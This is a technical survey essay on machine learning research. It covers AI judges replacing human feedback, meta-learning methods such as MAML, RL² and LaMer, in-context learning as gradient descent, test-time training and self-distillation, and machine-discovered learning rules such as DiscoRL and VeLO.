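In experiments, researchers have replaced most human labelling for summaries and ordinary conversation, and the entire reward from human feedback for mathematics and code where answers can be checked reliably. Rubrics and AI judges have replaced much of the human feedback in a few professional fields, but only on small models, and the results were judged mostly by other AI models. The three-step form of RLHF looks unnecessary for these purposes.

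In all the experiments here, people still decided what counts as good. They wrote the principles for *Constitutional AI*, the professional rubrics and the tests that programs had to pass. A developer could ask an AI model to write these too, but would still need a way to know whether people accept the result. No one has shown that a fixed judge remains reliable under unlimited training, either. Ye and Benton's grader needed new criticism as the model changed, and a strong AI model could provide it only because it was better than the model in training. Developers training the most capable system in existence would have no stronger model to provide that criticism.

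Humans did the final evaluation in *Constitutional AI* and in Lee and colleagues' comparison. In the 2026 experiments with rubrics, written feedback and user replies, AI models did most of the evaluation. If the training and testing judges share a bias, an experiment can appear to succeed even though people would prefer the old model. Periodic human comparisons would reveal this and would need far fewer people than training a reward model does.

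None of these experiments removed preference data from all three of the model, its judges and its teachers. A full test would do so, exclude chatbot text from the pretraining data as far as possible, and ask people to compare the result with an otherwise identical model that used preference data. R1-Zero comes closest to this test. Its poor readability suggests that removing preference data would lose something of value, but does not suggest that only human comparisons could restore it.

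## Experiments on meta-learning against ordinary large-scale training

Developers can train a model on mathematics and code without human comparisons and lose little. To test deliberate meta-learning in a similar way, researchers drop the objective that rewards performance after adaptation, train on the same tasks in the ordinary way, and see whether the model adapts less well to new tasks. They have done this for image recognition and, since 2025, for language models that play games and use websites. Ordinary training mostly caught up in image recognition, but meta-learning did better in the language-model experiments. The difference seems to depend on how much the model must find out for itself in a new task.

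### Starting weights that learn quickly

The method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine tried on sine waves, known as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting weights from which one step of learning fits a new task well. To improve those weights it needs the gradient of the error after that step, which involves a gradient of a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\right) \nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

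The last factor is the ordinary gradient, taken at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The bracket accounts for how moving the starting weights also changes the inner step. In it, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L_i$ contains the second derivatives, which measure the curvature of the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and two tasks. Its error is $\theta^2/2$ on task A and $9(\theta-10)^2/2$ on task B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, one inner step covers 10% of the distance to A's best weight and 90% of the distance to B's. Ordinary training minimises the total error before any adaptation and settles at 9. MAML minimises the total error after one inner step on each task and settles at 1, because the inner step covers most of the distance to B's best weight from any starting point.

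| Starting weight | Total error before the inner step | Total error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (ordinary training) | 45 | 33 |
| 1 (MAML) | 365 | 4 |

MAML's starting weight performs much worse before adaptation to a task but much better after it. If both tasks were equally quick to learn, the two methods would produce the same starting weight, so the meta-learning objective would add nothing.

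Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The network is given one or five labelled examples of each of five unfamiliar kinds of object, then classifies new pictures of them. Random guessing would score 20%. With one example of each kind, MAML scored 48.7%, while a network trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the examples scored 28.9%. With five examples, MAML scored 63.1% and the fine-tuned network 49.8%. Leaving out the second derivatives hardly changed MAML's results, so most of the benefit came from measuring the error after the inner step.

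Two years later, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested how much the network learned in the inner loop. The network has a head, the final layer that assigns labels, and a body, the earlier layers that turn a picture into useful features. The head has to change for every task, because the same output might stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next. When the researchers froze the body during adaptation, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They then removed the head and labelled each new picture by how similar its features were to those of the examples. This version changed no weights for a new task, yet it scored 48.0% with one example and 62.2% with five.

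MAML had therefore succeeded mainly by learning features that suited new tasks without further change. The outer objective still helped it learn them. When Raghu and colleagues applied the same similarity rule to features from a network of the same kind trained as an ordinary classifier, they got 39.7% accuracy with one example, compared with 48.4% for MAML's features.

That advantage largely disappeared with a better network and a better way of using its features. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, merged all the training tasks into one ordinary classification task. They trained a 12-layer network on it, discarded the final layer, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the features of the few labelled examples. Their comparison includes MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that used the same type of network:

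| Method | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary features, linear classifier | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 64.8% | 82.1% |

Self-distillation trains a fresh copy of the network to match both the correct labels and the old copy's predictions. It accounts for the clear lead in the last row, and a meta-learning method might also benefit from it. Without it, the two approaches are about equal on this test. MAML's 48.7% came from a much smaller network, so the 13-point difference between it and the ordinary features is weak evidence about which training objective is better.

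Ordinary features did better still on tieredImageNet, whose designers kept the test categories further from the training ones. With one example, they scored 69.7% to MetaOptNet's 66.0%. However, *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method that makes the body learn quickly in the inner loop, beat MAML when the test pictures came from a different dataset, so reusing features may be the wrong strategy when new tasks differ enough from old ones.

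### Learning that stays in the activations

In a bandit problem, an agent faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of pulls between finding the best machine and using it. Good features don't help, because a machine's appearance doesn't show how often it pays, so the agent has to learn this by trying it.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on thousands of random problems of this kind. The network received its own last action and reward as input, and kept its memory for as long as it faced the same machines. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this objective does not explicitly include exploration. The network has to learn to explore because information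 from early pulls helps it earn more reward from later ones.

With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal under certain conditions. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it caught up. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. The theoretical argument from prediction does not rule out this kind of failure either.

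In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently obtained similar results with a network of only 48 memory units. After they froze its weights at the end of 20,000 training problems, the network still learned each new pair of machines well enough to beat two standard human-designed rules, Thompson sampling and UCB, though it did less well than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its input, its performance dropped to chance.

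They also trained networks on pairs of machines whose odds were linked. Suppose one machine in each pair pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. A single win then makes it 90% likely that the player has found the better machine. A rule designed for unrelated machines ignores this link and wastes pulls on checking both, whereas a network trained on linked pairs can learn it.

These experiments compare meta-learning with a very weak alternative, a network with no memory of its rewards. Such a network must pick the same machine every time, so if the two machines are equally likely to be the better one, it does no better than chance, however large it is. Scale can replace the meta-learning objective only in a system that already has a memory and varied experience, as language models do.

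DeepMind took the same approach much further with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, which it sees through a first-person camera. The world can generate over $10^{40}$ tasks. Many have hidden rules that AdA has to discover by experiment, for example that two particular objects vanish when they touch and a third appears. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and in training AdA had up to six attempts at a task. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts.

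Scale was essential to AdA, whose largest versions had more than 500 million parameters. Plain recurrent networks of the kind used in 2016 could not adapt in this world, so DeepMind used a transformer. It also selected training tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability, because most random tasks were far too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from. Adaptation improved predictably with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the richness of the tasks.

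AdA adapted within minutes to hand-designed tasks that DeepMind had kept out of its training, about as quickly as trained human players. This is the most impressive result for deliberate meta-learning, but the comparison favours AdA because it had trained on a vast number of tasks in the same world with the same kinds of objects. There is no evidence that it could learn a task outside that world. The experiment also doesn't compare meta-learning with scale, since DeepMind used both.

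### How a transformer can carry out gradient descent

AdA's learning procedure is hidden in the activations of a large network, but researchers can compare such a procedure with a known algorithm on simpler tasks. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each sequence used a new function, which the transformer was not shown. When the functions were linear, the trained transformer predicted the next output about as accurately as least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. Transformers trained this way could also learn small decision trees and neural networks from examples.

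Von Oswald and colleagues proposed an explanation the same year in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in today's language models, can make exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. Linear attention multiplies the new input by each earlier input and uses the products to weight the earlier outputs.

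Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the model has to predict its output. The hidden rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent fits a line $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$, by reducing half the sum of the squared errors. At the start the gradient is

$$-\sum_i x_i y_i = -(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$$

With a step size of 0.1, one step moves $w$ to 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3. Linear attention never calculates $w$. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these as weights on the earlier outputs:

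$$0.1 \times (3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4) = 3$$

The two predictions agree for any examples, because both calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. A second layer can take a second step if it uses the errors that remain after the first. These errors are 1 and 2, so $w$ rises by 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2), to 1.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention on regression problems, the learned weights did almost the same calculation.

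This is an example of training producing an already known algorithm. But Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, note that researchers understand in-context learning this precisely only for linear attention and linear regression, a setting Wu and colleagues consider far removed from real use. They created three types of classification task, each solved optimally by a different human-designed meta-learning method. A transformer trained on a mixture of all three did about as well on each type as the specialised method, while none of the human-designed methods could learn the mixture well. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned its own algorithm to fit its training data, and that this flexibility also limits how well it generalises to other data.

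How far such an algorithm generalises depends on how many tasks it has trained on. A model that has memorised two lines with slopes of 1 and 3 will make wrong predictions for a line with a slope of 5. In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on fixed sets of linear functions. Transformers trained on few functions behaved as though no others existed, while those trained on more than a certain number learned a general method of fitting lines that also worked on functions they had never seen.

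Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had found a similar change in 2022 with images. They made a very large number of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels differently for each task and shuffling the labels. Transformers trained on few of these tasks memorised them. Large enough transformers trained on enough tasks learned to learn, and could then classify pictures from other collections given only labelled examples.

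Both results suggest that variety matters as much as size, and ordinary text is extremely varied. This supports the view that in-context learning in language models is a by-product of pretraining. The support is indirect because each training sequence for these small transformers consisted of examples from a single task, so the training objective directly rewarded learning from examples. Only part of a language model's training text has that form. The experiments also don't settle whether a language model is learning a new task or recognising an old one.

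### Language models trained across several attempts

Even if language models already learn from context as a by-product of training, they are poor at exploring, which is one reason to try adding an explicit objective for learning from context. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tend to settle on a fixed way of acting and then fail to adapt when it doesn't work.

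In their Minesweeper experiments, for example, an agent trained with RLOO, one of the ordinary methods, cleared 48.8% of boards on the first attempt and 51.6% within three. If any attempt at any board had an independent 48.8% chance of success, the agent would have cleared 87% within three. Some boards are harder than others, which explains part of the shortfall, but the agent evidently gained very little from trying again.

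Their alternative, called LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts at the same problem. After each failure the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Training credits the first attempt with

$$G = g_1 + 0.6\,g_2 + 0.36\,g_3$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the rewards from the three attempts. The number 0.6 sets how much a later success is worth, and squaring it gives the 0.36. The reflections are part of the training too, because the agent receives credit for a reflection if the next attempt goes well.

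Suppose an agent has three attempts at a task. It can guess each time, with a 30% chance of success, or spend the first attempt exploring, which never succeeds but gives each later attempt a 90% chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the first attempt, so guessing is worth 0.30 and exploring is worth 0. LaMer's objective also counts success on later attempts, multiplied here by 0.6 for each earlier attempt. Guessing is then worth 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.48, and exploring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.57. With a weight of 0.4, guessing would be worth more again, so the better strategy depends on how much the developer values later attempts.

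Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with LaMer, a meta-learning method. To make the comparison fair, they gave each method 24 attempts at each problem, all separate for ordinary reinforcement learning and in eight groups of three for LaMer. LaMer led by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by 14 on Minesweeper and by 19 on Webshop, a simulated shopping site. It also did better on harder versions of the problems and on kinds of problems not used in training.

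This is the closest thing to a direct test of deliberate meta-learning in a language model, and the gains are large. But ordinary reinforcement learning had already achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model, which cleared only 4.5% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt. The test also suits LaMer because the agent always restarts the same problem from the same position. An assistant asked to send an email or move money usually can't make three attempts from the same starting point. The model also had only 4 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much larger one would explore well enough without LaMer's training objective.

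*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to games against other agents. It rewards only the final attempt, so the agent can use the earlier ones to study its opponents. In the example above, guessing would then be worth 0.30 and exploring 0.90, which gives the agent a much stronger incentive to explore. However, an agent trained this way has no reason to succeed early even when it can.

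These methods are close to ordinary training. LaMer uses standard reinforcement learning algorithms and changes only which attempts count towards the reward. If a developer joined three attempts into one long task with a reward at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning would also encourage exploration, as it already can for coding agents. As training tasks get longer, meta-learning could become part of ordinary reinforcement learning without developers deciding to adopt it.

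It is hard to tell how much of this leading laboratories already do. In *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, Nottingham (2025) looked through that year's meta-learning papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and found mostly narrow applications such as motion planning. Nottingham infers that companies are doing the important work privately, but they might equally have tried it and found it wasn't worth the cost.

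### Moving a session into the weights

When a session ends, LaMer's agents forget what they learned in it. A system that works for years would need to keep some of what it learns, and storing this in context takes far more memory per token than storing it in weights. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of updating a model's weights from what it has just seen. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks after training on new data.

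Test-time training avoids the danger by making temporary changes. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, they made extra training problems from its own examples by hiding one pair at a time and rotating or recolouring the grids. They trained a small set of added weights on these problems, had the model solve the puzzle, and then discarded the added weights. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53.0% of one set of puzzles this way. On a collection of difficult language tasks, putting ten examples in the context gave 50.5% accuracy, and test-time training on the same examples raised it to 57.8%.

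These gains show that updating a model's weights on a few examples can teach it something that in-context learning misses. But the outer loop here was mostly ordinary training, so the gains don't show that a model must first be trained for such updates. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also soon overtook the ARC result, scoring 75.7% on a different set of ARC puzzles in December 2024. It used much more computation, with no known changes to its weights during the test.

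The network layer in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, which keeps learning as it processes text, does have an outer loop that prepares its weights for these updates. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues extended this approach in late 2025 with *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model continues to train on next-token prediction as it processes a long text, and its original training optimises the starting weights for this later training, much as MAML does. With 3 billion parameters, it benefited as much from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast on contexts of 128,000 tokens. It was far worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, presumably because the weights store a compressed version of the text. Here deliberate meta-learning reduces the computation needed for long contexts, but does not yet offer an ability that full attention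 lacks.

Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, generalises the inner and outer loop. It treats a model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each updating at its own speed. Some parts change with almost every token and others rarely, so recent events and long-term knowledge are stored separately. Their model, Hope, predicted text better than transformers of similar size, but the largest comparisons used about 1.3 billion parameters. Many architectures have looked better than transformers at that size without replacing them.

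On-policy self-distillation, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used to train models from users' replies, makes lasting changes to a model and needs no new architecture. The teacher is the same model as the student but receives extra information. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) compares three versions, which differ mainly in what that information is. In OPSD, it is the correct answer to a problem with a checkable result. In SDPO, it is feedback from the task itself, such as an error message. SDFT is designed for absorbing new knowledge.

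Suppose a model writes a 500-token program that crashes because one token sets the wrong limit on a loop. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gives all 500 tokens the same negative signal. In SDPO, the same model rereads the program alongside the error message, so the faulty token gets a strong negative signal and most of the others get almost none. This works only if the model can use the error message to locate the fault, so SDPO depends on in-context learning.

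*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested SDPO for forgetting by training a model on programming problems, then measuring its performance on following instructions, open-ended questions and general knowledge. SDPO balanced gains in programming against losses elsewhere better than GRPO did. Training the model to imitate its teacher's written answers led to smaller gains and larger losses. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs.

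The stronger claim is that a model could go on learning new tasks this way indefinitely. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, SDFT, the method of *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), is supposed to let models learn new tasks almost seamlessly, without catastrophic forgetting. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) is about the limits of self-distillation in continual post-training, and one of the models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' replies became slightly worse at difficult technical prompts. A single loss of that size would be tolerable, but the losses could become serious in a system that updated itself every week.

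None of these three versions is deliberate meta-learning, because nothing in the model's original training rewards it for improving when its weights are later updated. Gurumurthy argues in *Meta-Learning* that developers should add such a reward. He thinks fine-tuning is fragile because developers treat a model's ability to benefit from it as a lucky side effect. He proposes training models on a wide range of adaptation problems, such as learning an unfamiliar codebase from its past bug fixes, and scoring them on new requests after their weights have changed. This would be MAML's objective on a far larger scale, with far more varied tasks. Gurumurthy offers no experiments, and better features removed most of MAML's advantage on images, which is a reason for caution. But adapting to a private codebase requires facts that no pretrained features could contain, so it may be a fairer test.

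### Whether scale is enough

In these experiments, deliberate meta-learning had a clear advantage when a model could retry an unfamiliar problem and ordinary training would have rewarded each attempt separately. Scale might still provide the same advantage. Testing this would require training models of several sizes with and without the meta-learning objective, using the same total compute for both versions, and testing them on problems unlike any in training. Developers could eventually drop the objective if LaMer's lead shrank steadily as the models grew, but they would have a strong reason to keep it if the lead stayed at 10 to 20 points.

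Until someone does this, ordinary training that produces in-context learning as a by-product has the better record for general use, because every capable language model learns from context and very few of their published recipes mention meta-learning. An explicit meta-learning objective is most likely to persist in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where it is easy to add. Its prospects are less certain for learning in the weights, because self-distillation already lets a model keep some of what it learned in a session without one, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained to update itself well would retain more or forget less.

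## Experiments with machine-designed training algorithms

MAML searches for good starting weights, and LaMer changes which attempts earn a reward, but both then train the model with an update rule that people wrote. Other researchers have tried to have a machine produce the rule, either by training a neural network to serve as the rule or by having a language model write it as code. The most informative results come from testing the rule on tasks that weren't used to find it, and from comparing it with well-tuned human-written rules at equal compute.

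### How DiscoRL learns a learning rule

A reinforcement learning rule determines how an agent changes after each piece of experience. Under the DQN rule, the agent predicts how much reward will follow each action. Suppose it predicts 5, then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where its best prediction is 6. If the rule discounts future reward by 1% per step, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, and training moves the prediction part of the way there. People chose both what the agent predicts and how to calculate the target.

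DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, leaves most of this to a neural network called the meta-network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature* as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, and they summarise it on a project page, *disco rl*. The meta-network receives a stretch of an agent's experience, including the rewards, the points where an episode ended, and the agent's own action probabilities and predictions. Its outputs are targets for those probabilities and predictions. Slightly simplified, the agent's weights $\theta$ then change so as to reduce

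$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y \,\|\, y_\theta)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are the agent's action probabilities and predictions, and $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$ are the targets. If the agent gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the target is 0.7, training makes the action more likely.

Some of the predictions have no preset meaning. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the targets it sets for them are noise at first. The predictions become useful only if the search finds something worth predicting. After the search, Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carried information about large rewards in the near future and about how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

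The outer loop improves the meta-network. A large population of agents learns at the same time, each in its own environment, and all of them share one meta-network. After a number of updates, the system estimates how much reward the agents now earn and how a small change in the meta-network's weights $\eta$ would have altered that. The aim is to find

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; E_{\mathcal{E}}\, E_{\theta_0}\,[\,G\,]$$

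where $G$ is the reward that an agent earns after learning with the rule, averaged over environments $\mathcal{E}$ and starting weights $\theta_0$.

The calculation is easier to follow for a rule with a single adjustable number, $\eta$. Suppose an agent picks actions A and B equally often, tries A and wins, and the rule adds $\eta$ to the log-odds of A. With $\eta$ at 1, the probability of A rises to 0.73. If A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, a slightly larger $\eta$ would have increased the agent's expected reward, at a rate of 0.197 per unit of $\eta$. If A gives that reward only 40% of the time and B gives it 60% of the time, the win was lucky, and a slightly larger $\eta$ would have reduced the expected reward, at a rate of 0.039 per unit. The outer loop averages the two effects, so it raises $\eta$ if both environments are equally common and lowers it if the second is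 more than five times as common as the first. DiscoRL does this for all the weights of a neural network by differentiating through the agents' updates, much as MAML differentiates through its inner step.

So the choice of environments largely determines the resulting rule. People still make that choice, and they also designed the meta-network and the outer loop's learning rule.

### Atari and the unseen games

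Oh and colleagues called their first large rule Disco57 because they discovered it using 57 Atari games. In their *Nature* paper, they scored each game so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1, then averaged the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games wouldn't dominate. New agents that learned with Disco57 scored 13.86, higher than with any earlier rule in the comparison, including PPO and MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. Disco57 also needed less computing time than MuZero.

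That score alone doesn't establish that the rule is general, because the new agents were tested on the same games used to discover it. Oh and colleagues therefore froze the rule and tested it on other games. On ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, it beat the published results of PPO and MuZero. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and would have placed third among more than 40 entries in a 2021 contest on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The rule transferred to these games even though they look different from Atari games and have different actions.

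Adding the 16 ProcGen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the search produced a stronger rule, Disco103. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, neither of which was in the search. The kind of environment mattered as well as the number. Running the search on 57 simple grid worlds instead of 57 Atari games produced a rule that did much worse on Atari.

The search used a large but not extreme amount of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives the compute for Disco103 as 2,048 TPU cores (Google's AI chips) for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game. An agent in the standard Atari test trains for 200 million steps, so the search used about as much experience as three ordinary training runs on each game, although each step took more compute because the search differentiates through the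 updates. A company that trained many game-playing agents could quickly save as much compute as the search used. Developers of language models could do so only if the rule also worked for their models.

### The 2020 predecessor

Much of the same team had tried the idea five years earlier. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which the team found using 15 toy environments, most of them small grids with objects to collect. LPG's inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the action the agent took, and the agent's predictions before and after that action. Because these inputs don't include the agent's observations or the list of possible actions, engineers can use LPG to train an agent on a completely different game.

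The agent's predictions were 30 numbers with no set meaning. Most human-designed rules rely on a value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow a given situation, discounting later rewards. To test whether LPG had found a substitute, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to work out the true values from the 30 numbers. The network could do this almost as accurately as from a conventional value function, and could also recover values at discount factors that LPG had not been using. A reward 20 steps away counts for 90% of its size at a discount factor of 0.995 but only 12% at 0.9, so the predictions carried information about both distant and near-term rewards, which a conventional value function cannot do with a single number.

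A version of LPG that had to use a human-designed value function trained more stably but produced a rule that performed worse.

LPG beat A2C, a standard human-designed rule, on most of its toy environments. It also transferred to Atari, which was not used in the search, and produced agents that outscored humans on 14 games. But it did worse than A2C on Atari overall. People also had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand for each new kind of environment. LPG's Atari results improved quickly as the researchers added toy environments, and they guessed that a larger set might yield a general-purpose rule. DiscoRL's results five years later support that guess for games.

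### What other researchers found with Disco103

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, so others have been able to test it. Gaspard trained new agents with it on six games and control tasks and compared it with DQN. He also used the DiscoRL method to find a rule of his own, GREMLIN, on 16 games that were themselves random neural networks, which he had screened to make sure an agent could learn something in them. This is a small version of the environment generation that Clune considered the hardest part of his programme. The scores after 4 million steps were:

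| Task | Random rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, which is over a decade old, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. The last four tasks are Atari games from the set used to develop Disco103, so the rule lost on two games from that set, Breakout and Space Invaders. However, Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and they trained for a fiftieth as many steps as in the standard test. He also used one learning rate for Disco103 throughout, and DQN always took its best action in the final test while the other agents kept some randomness. The results don't overturn the *Nature*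 paper, but a developer who used Disco103 in a new project without adjusting it might well be disappointed.

GREMLIN did better than a random rule in all 26 games Gaspard tried, including the six above and four random games held back from the search. So what it learned on artificial games transferred to some extent to human-designed ones, but it never beat DQN's average on a human-designed task. The search used about 225 million steps, roughly 1/150 as many as Disco57's, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether more steps would have closed the gap with DQN.

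Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied how Disco103 uses its memory, an internal state that the rule carries from one update to the next. In Catch, where a paddle has to catch a falling ball, agents could learn with a reward of either 0.001 or 1,000 points per catch. When Luo reset the rule's memory after each update, they could no longer learn from rewards below 1. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which engineers often have to do by hand.

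Another of Luo's experiments shows how comparisons between algorithms can mislead. He reversed the paddle's controls halfway through training, and Disco103 recovered much faster than DQN. But DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, nearly all of it from before the controls changed. When Luo gave both the same amount of storage, DQN recovered slightly faster. On other tasks, which algorithm did better varied. In a version of Catch that never restarts, Disco103 earned 94% of the possible reward and DQN earned 77%. In a tracking task, Disco103 earned 73% and DQN earned 96%.

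Disco103 was discovered in environments with one learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train teams, where each agent's partner is also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, apparently because their routines were less rigid and they collided less often.

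The same study found that a team can improve while one of its members gets worse. In a short navigation experiment, the team with a Disco103 agent gained 1.07 points. But when Luo and Li paired that trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the pair scored 0.12 points lower than two untrained agents. The partner had learned to compensate for the Disco103 agent's decline. With eight times as much training, Disco103 agents did better than MAPPO agents when paired with either familiar or unfamiliar partners. Transfer to teams therefore depends on the task and on how long the agents train.

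All of these tests, and those in the *Nature* paper, use games or simulated control, and none trains a language model. The rule would probably need redesigning before it could train one, because its agents make a separate set of 600 predictions for each possible action. That comes to 10,800 numbers for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 60 million at every token. Rewards in language-model training also tend to arrive once, after thousands of tokens, while most games give some feedback along the way. These may be solvable engineering problems, but until someone solves them, DiscoRL is evidence only that machines can design strong rules for game-playing agents, though it is an encouraging precedent for other uses.

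### VeLO and the cost of a general optimizer

DiscoRL's meta-network produces the targets, but an ordinary optimizer such as Adam still updates the weights to move the outputs toward them. A learned optimizer replaces the ordinary one. It could in principle be used for any training, including pretraining language models, which makes it a more direct threat to human-designed rules than DiscoRL.

The largest attempt so far is VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google described in 2022. For each layer of the network being trained, a small recurrent network receives inputs such as recent gradients, the loss and how much of the run remains. It then produces the weights of an even smaller network, which calculates the change to each weight in the layer. The researchers wanted a single optimizer for every task, with no settings to adjust.

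VeLO was trained by an evolutionary method. Each step adds a small random change to one copy of the optimizer's weights, subtracts the same change from another copy, and trains a network with each. If adding 0.1 to some weight gives a final loss of 2.0 and subtracting 0.1 gives 2.2, the estimated slope is (2.0 − 2.2)/0.2, or −1, so the weight should go up. This method avoids differentiating through thousands of training steps, which tends to give very unstable gradients, but it requires a huge number of training runs. Training VeLO took over 4,000 TPU-months on thousands of tasks, at least 20 times the compute used for Disco103, as far as the two can be compared.

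The researchers tested VeLO on 83 small tasks and reported that it was at least four times as fast as learning-rate-tuned Adam on half of them, and at least 16 times as fast on 14%. If a fourfold speedup had held for all training, VeLO would have saved as much compute as was used to train it once it had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of training with Adam.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, began with some enthusiasm for VeLO and ended up disputing its main claims. They tested it on four larger jobs from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: recognising photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. The other optimizers ran with default settings, so nobody had tuned them for these jobs. The score below reflects how quickly each optimizer reached a target within a time limit,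 and an optimizer that was fastest on every job would score 1:

| Optimizer | Target on training data | Target on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

VeLO's objective was to reduce the training loss quickly, but an untuned Adam easily beat it on that measure. Its good result on new data is harder to interpret because, on several of these tasks, fitting the training data too closely makes a network worse on new cases, so a less effective optimizer can do better on them. On photographs, for example, VeLO had a higher training loss than NAdamW (0.105 vs. 0.047) but a lower loss on new photographs (1.50 vs. 1.63). Rezk and colleagues think this effect accounts for some of VeLO's success. A practitioner who cares about new data might not mind the reason, though stopping Adam early could give a similar benefit.

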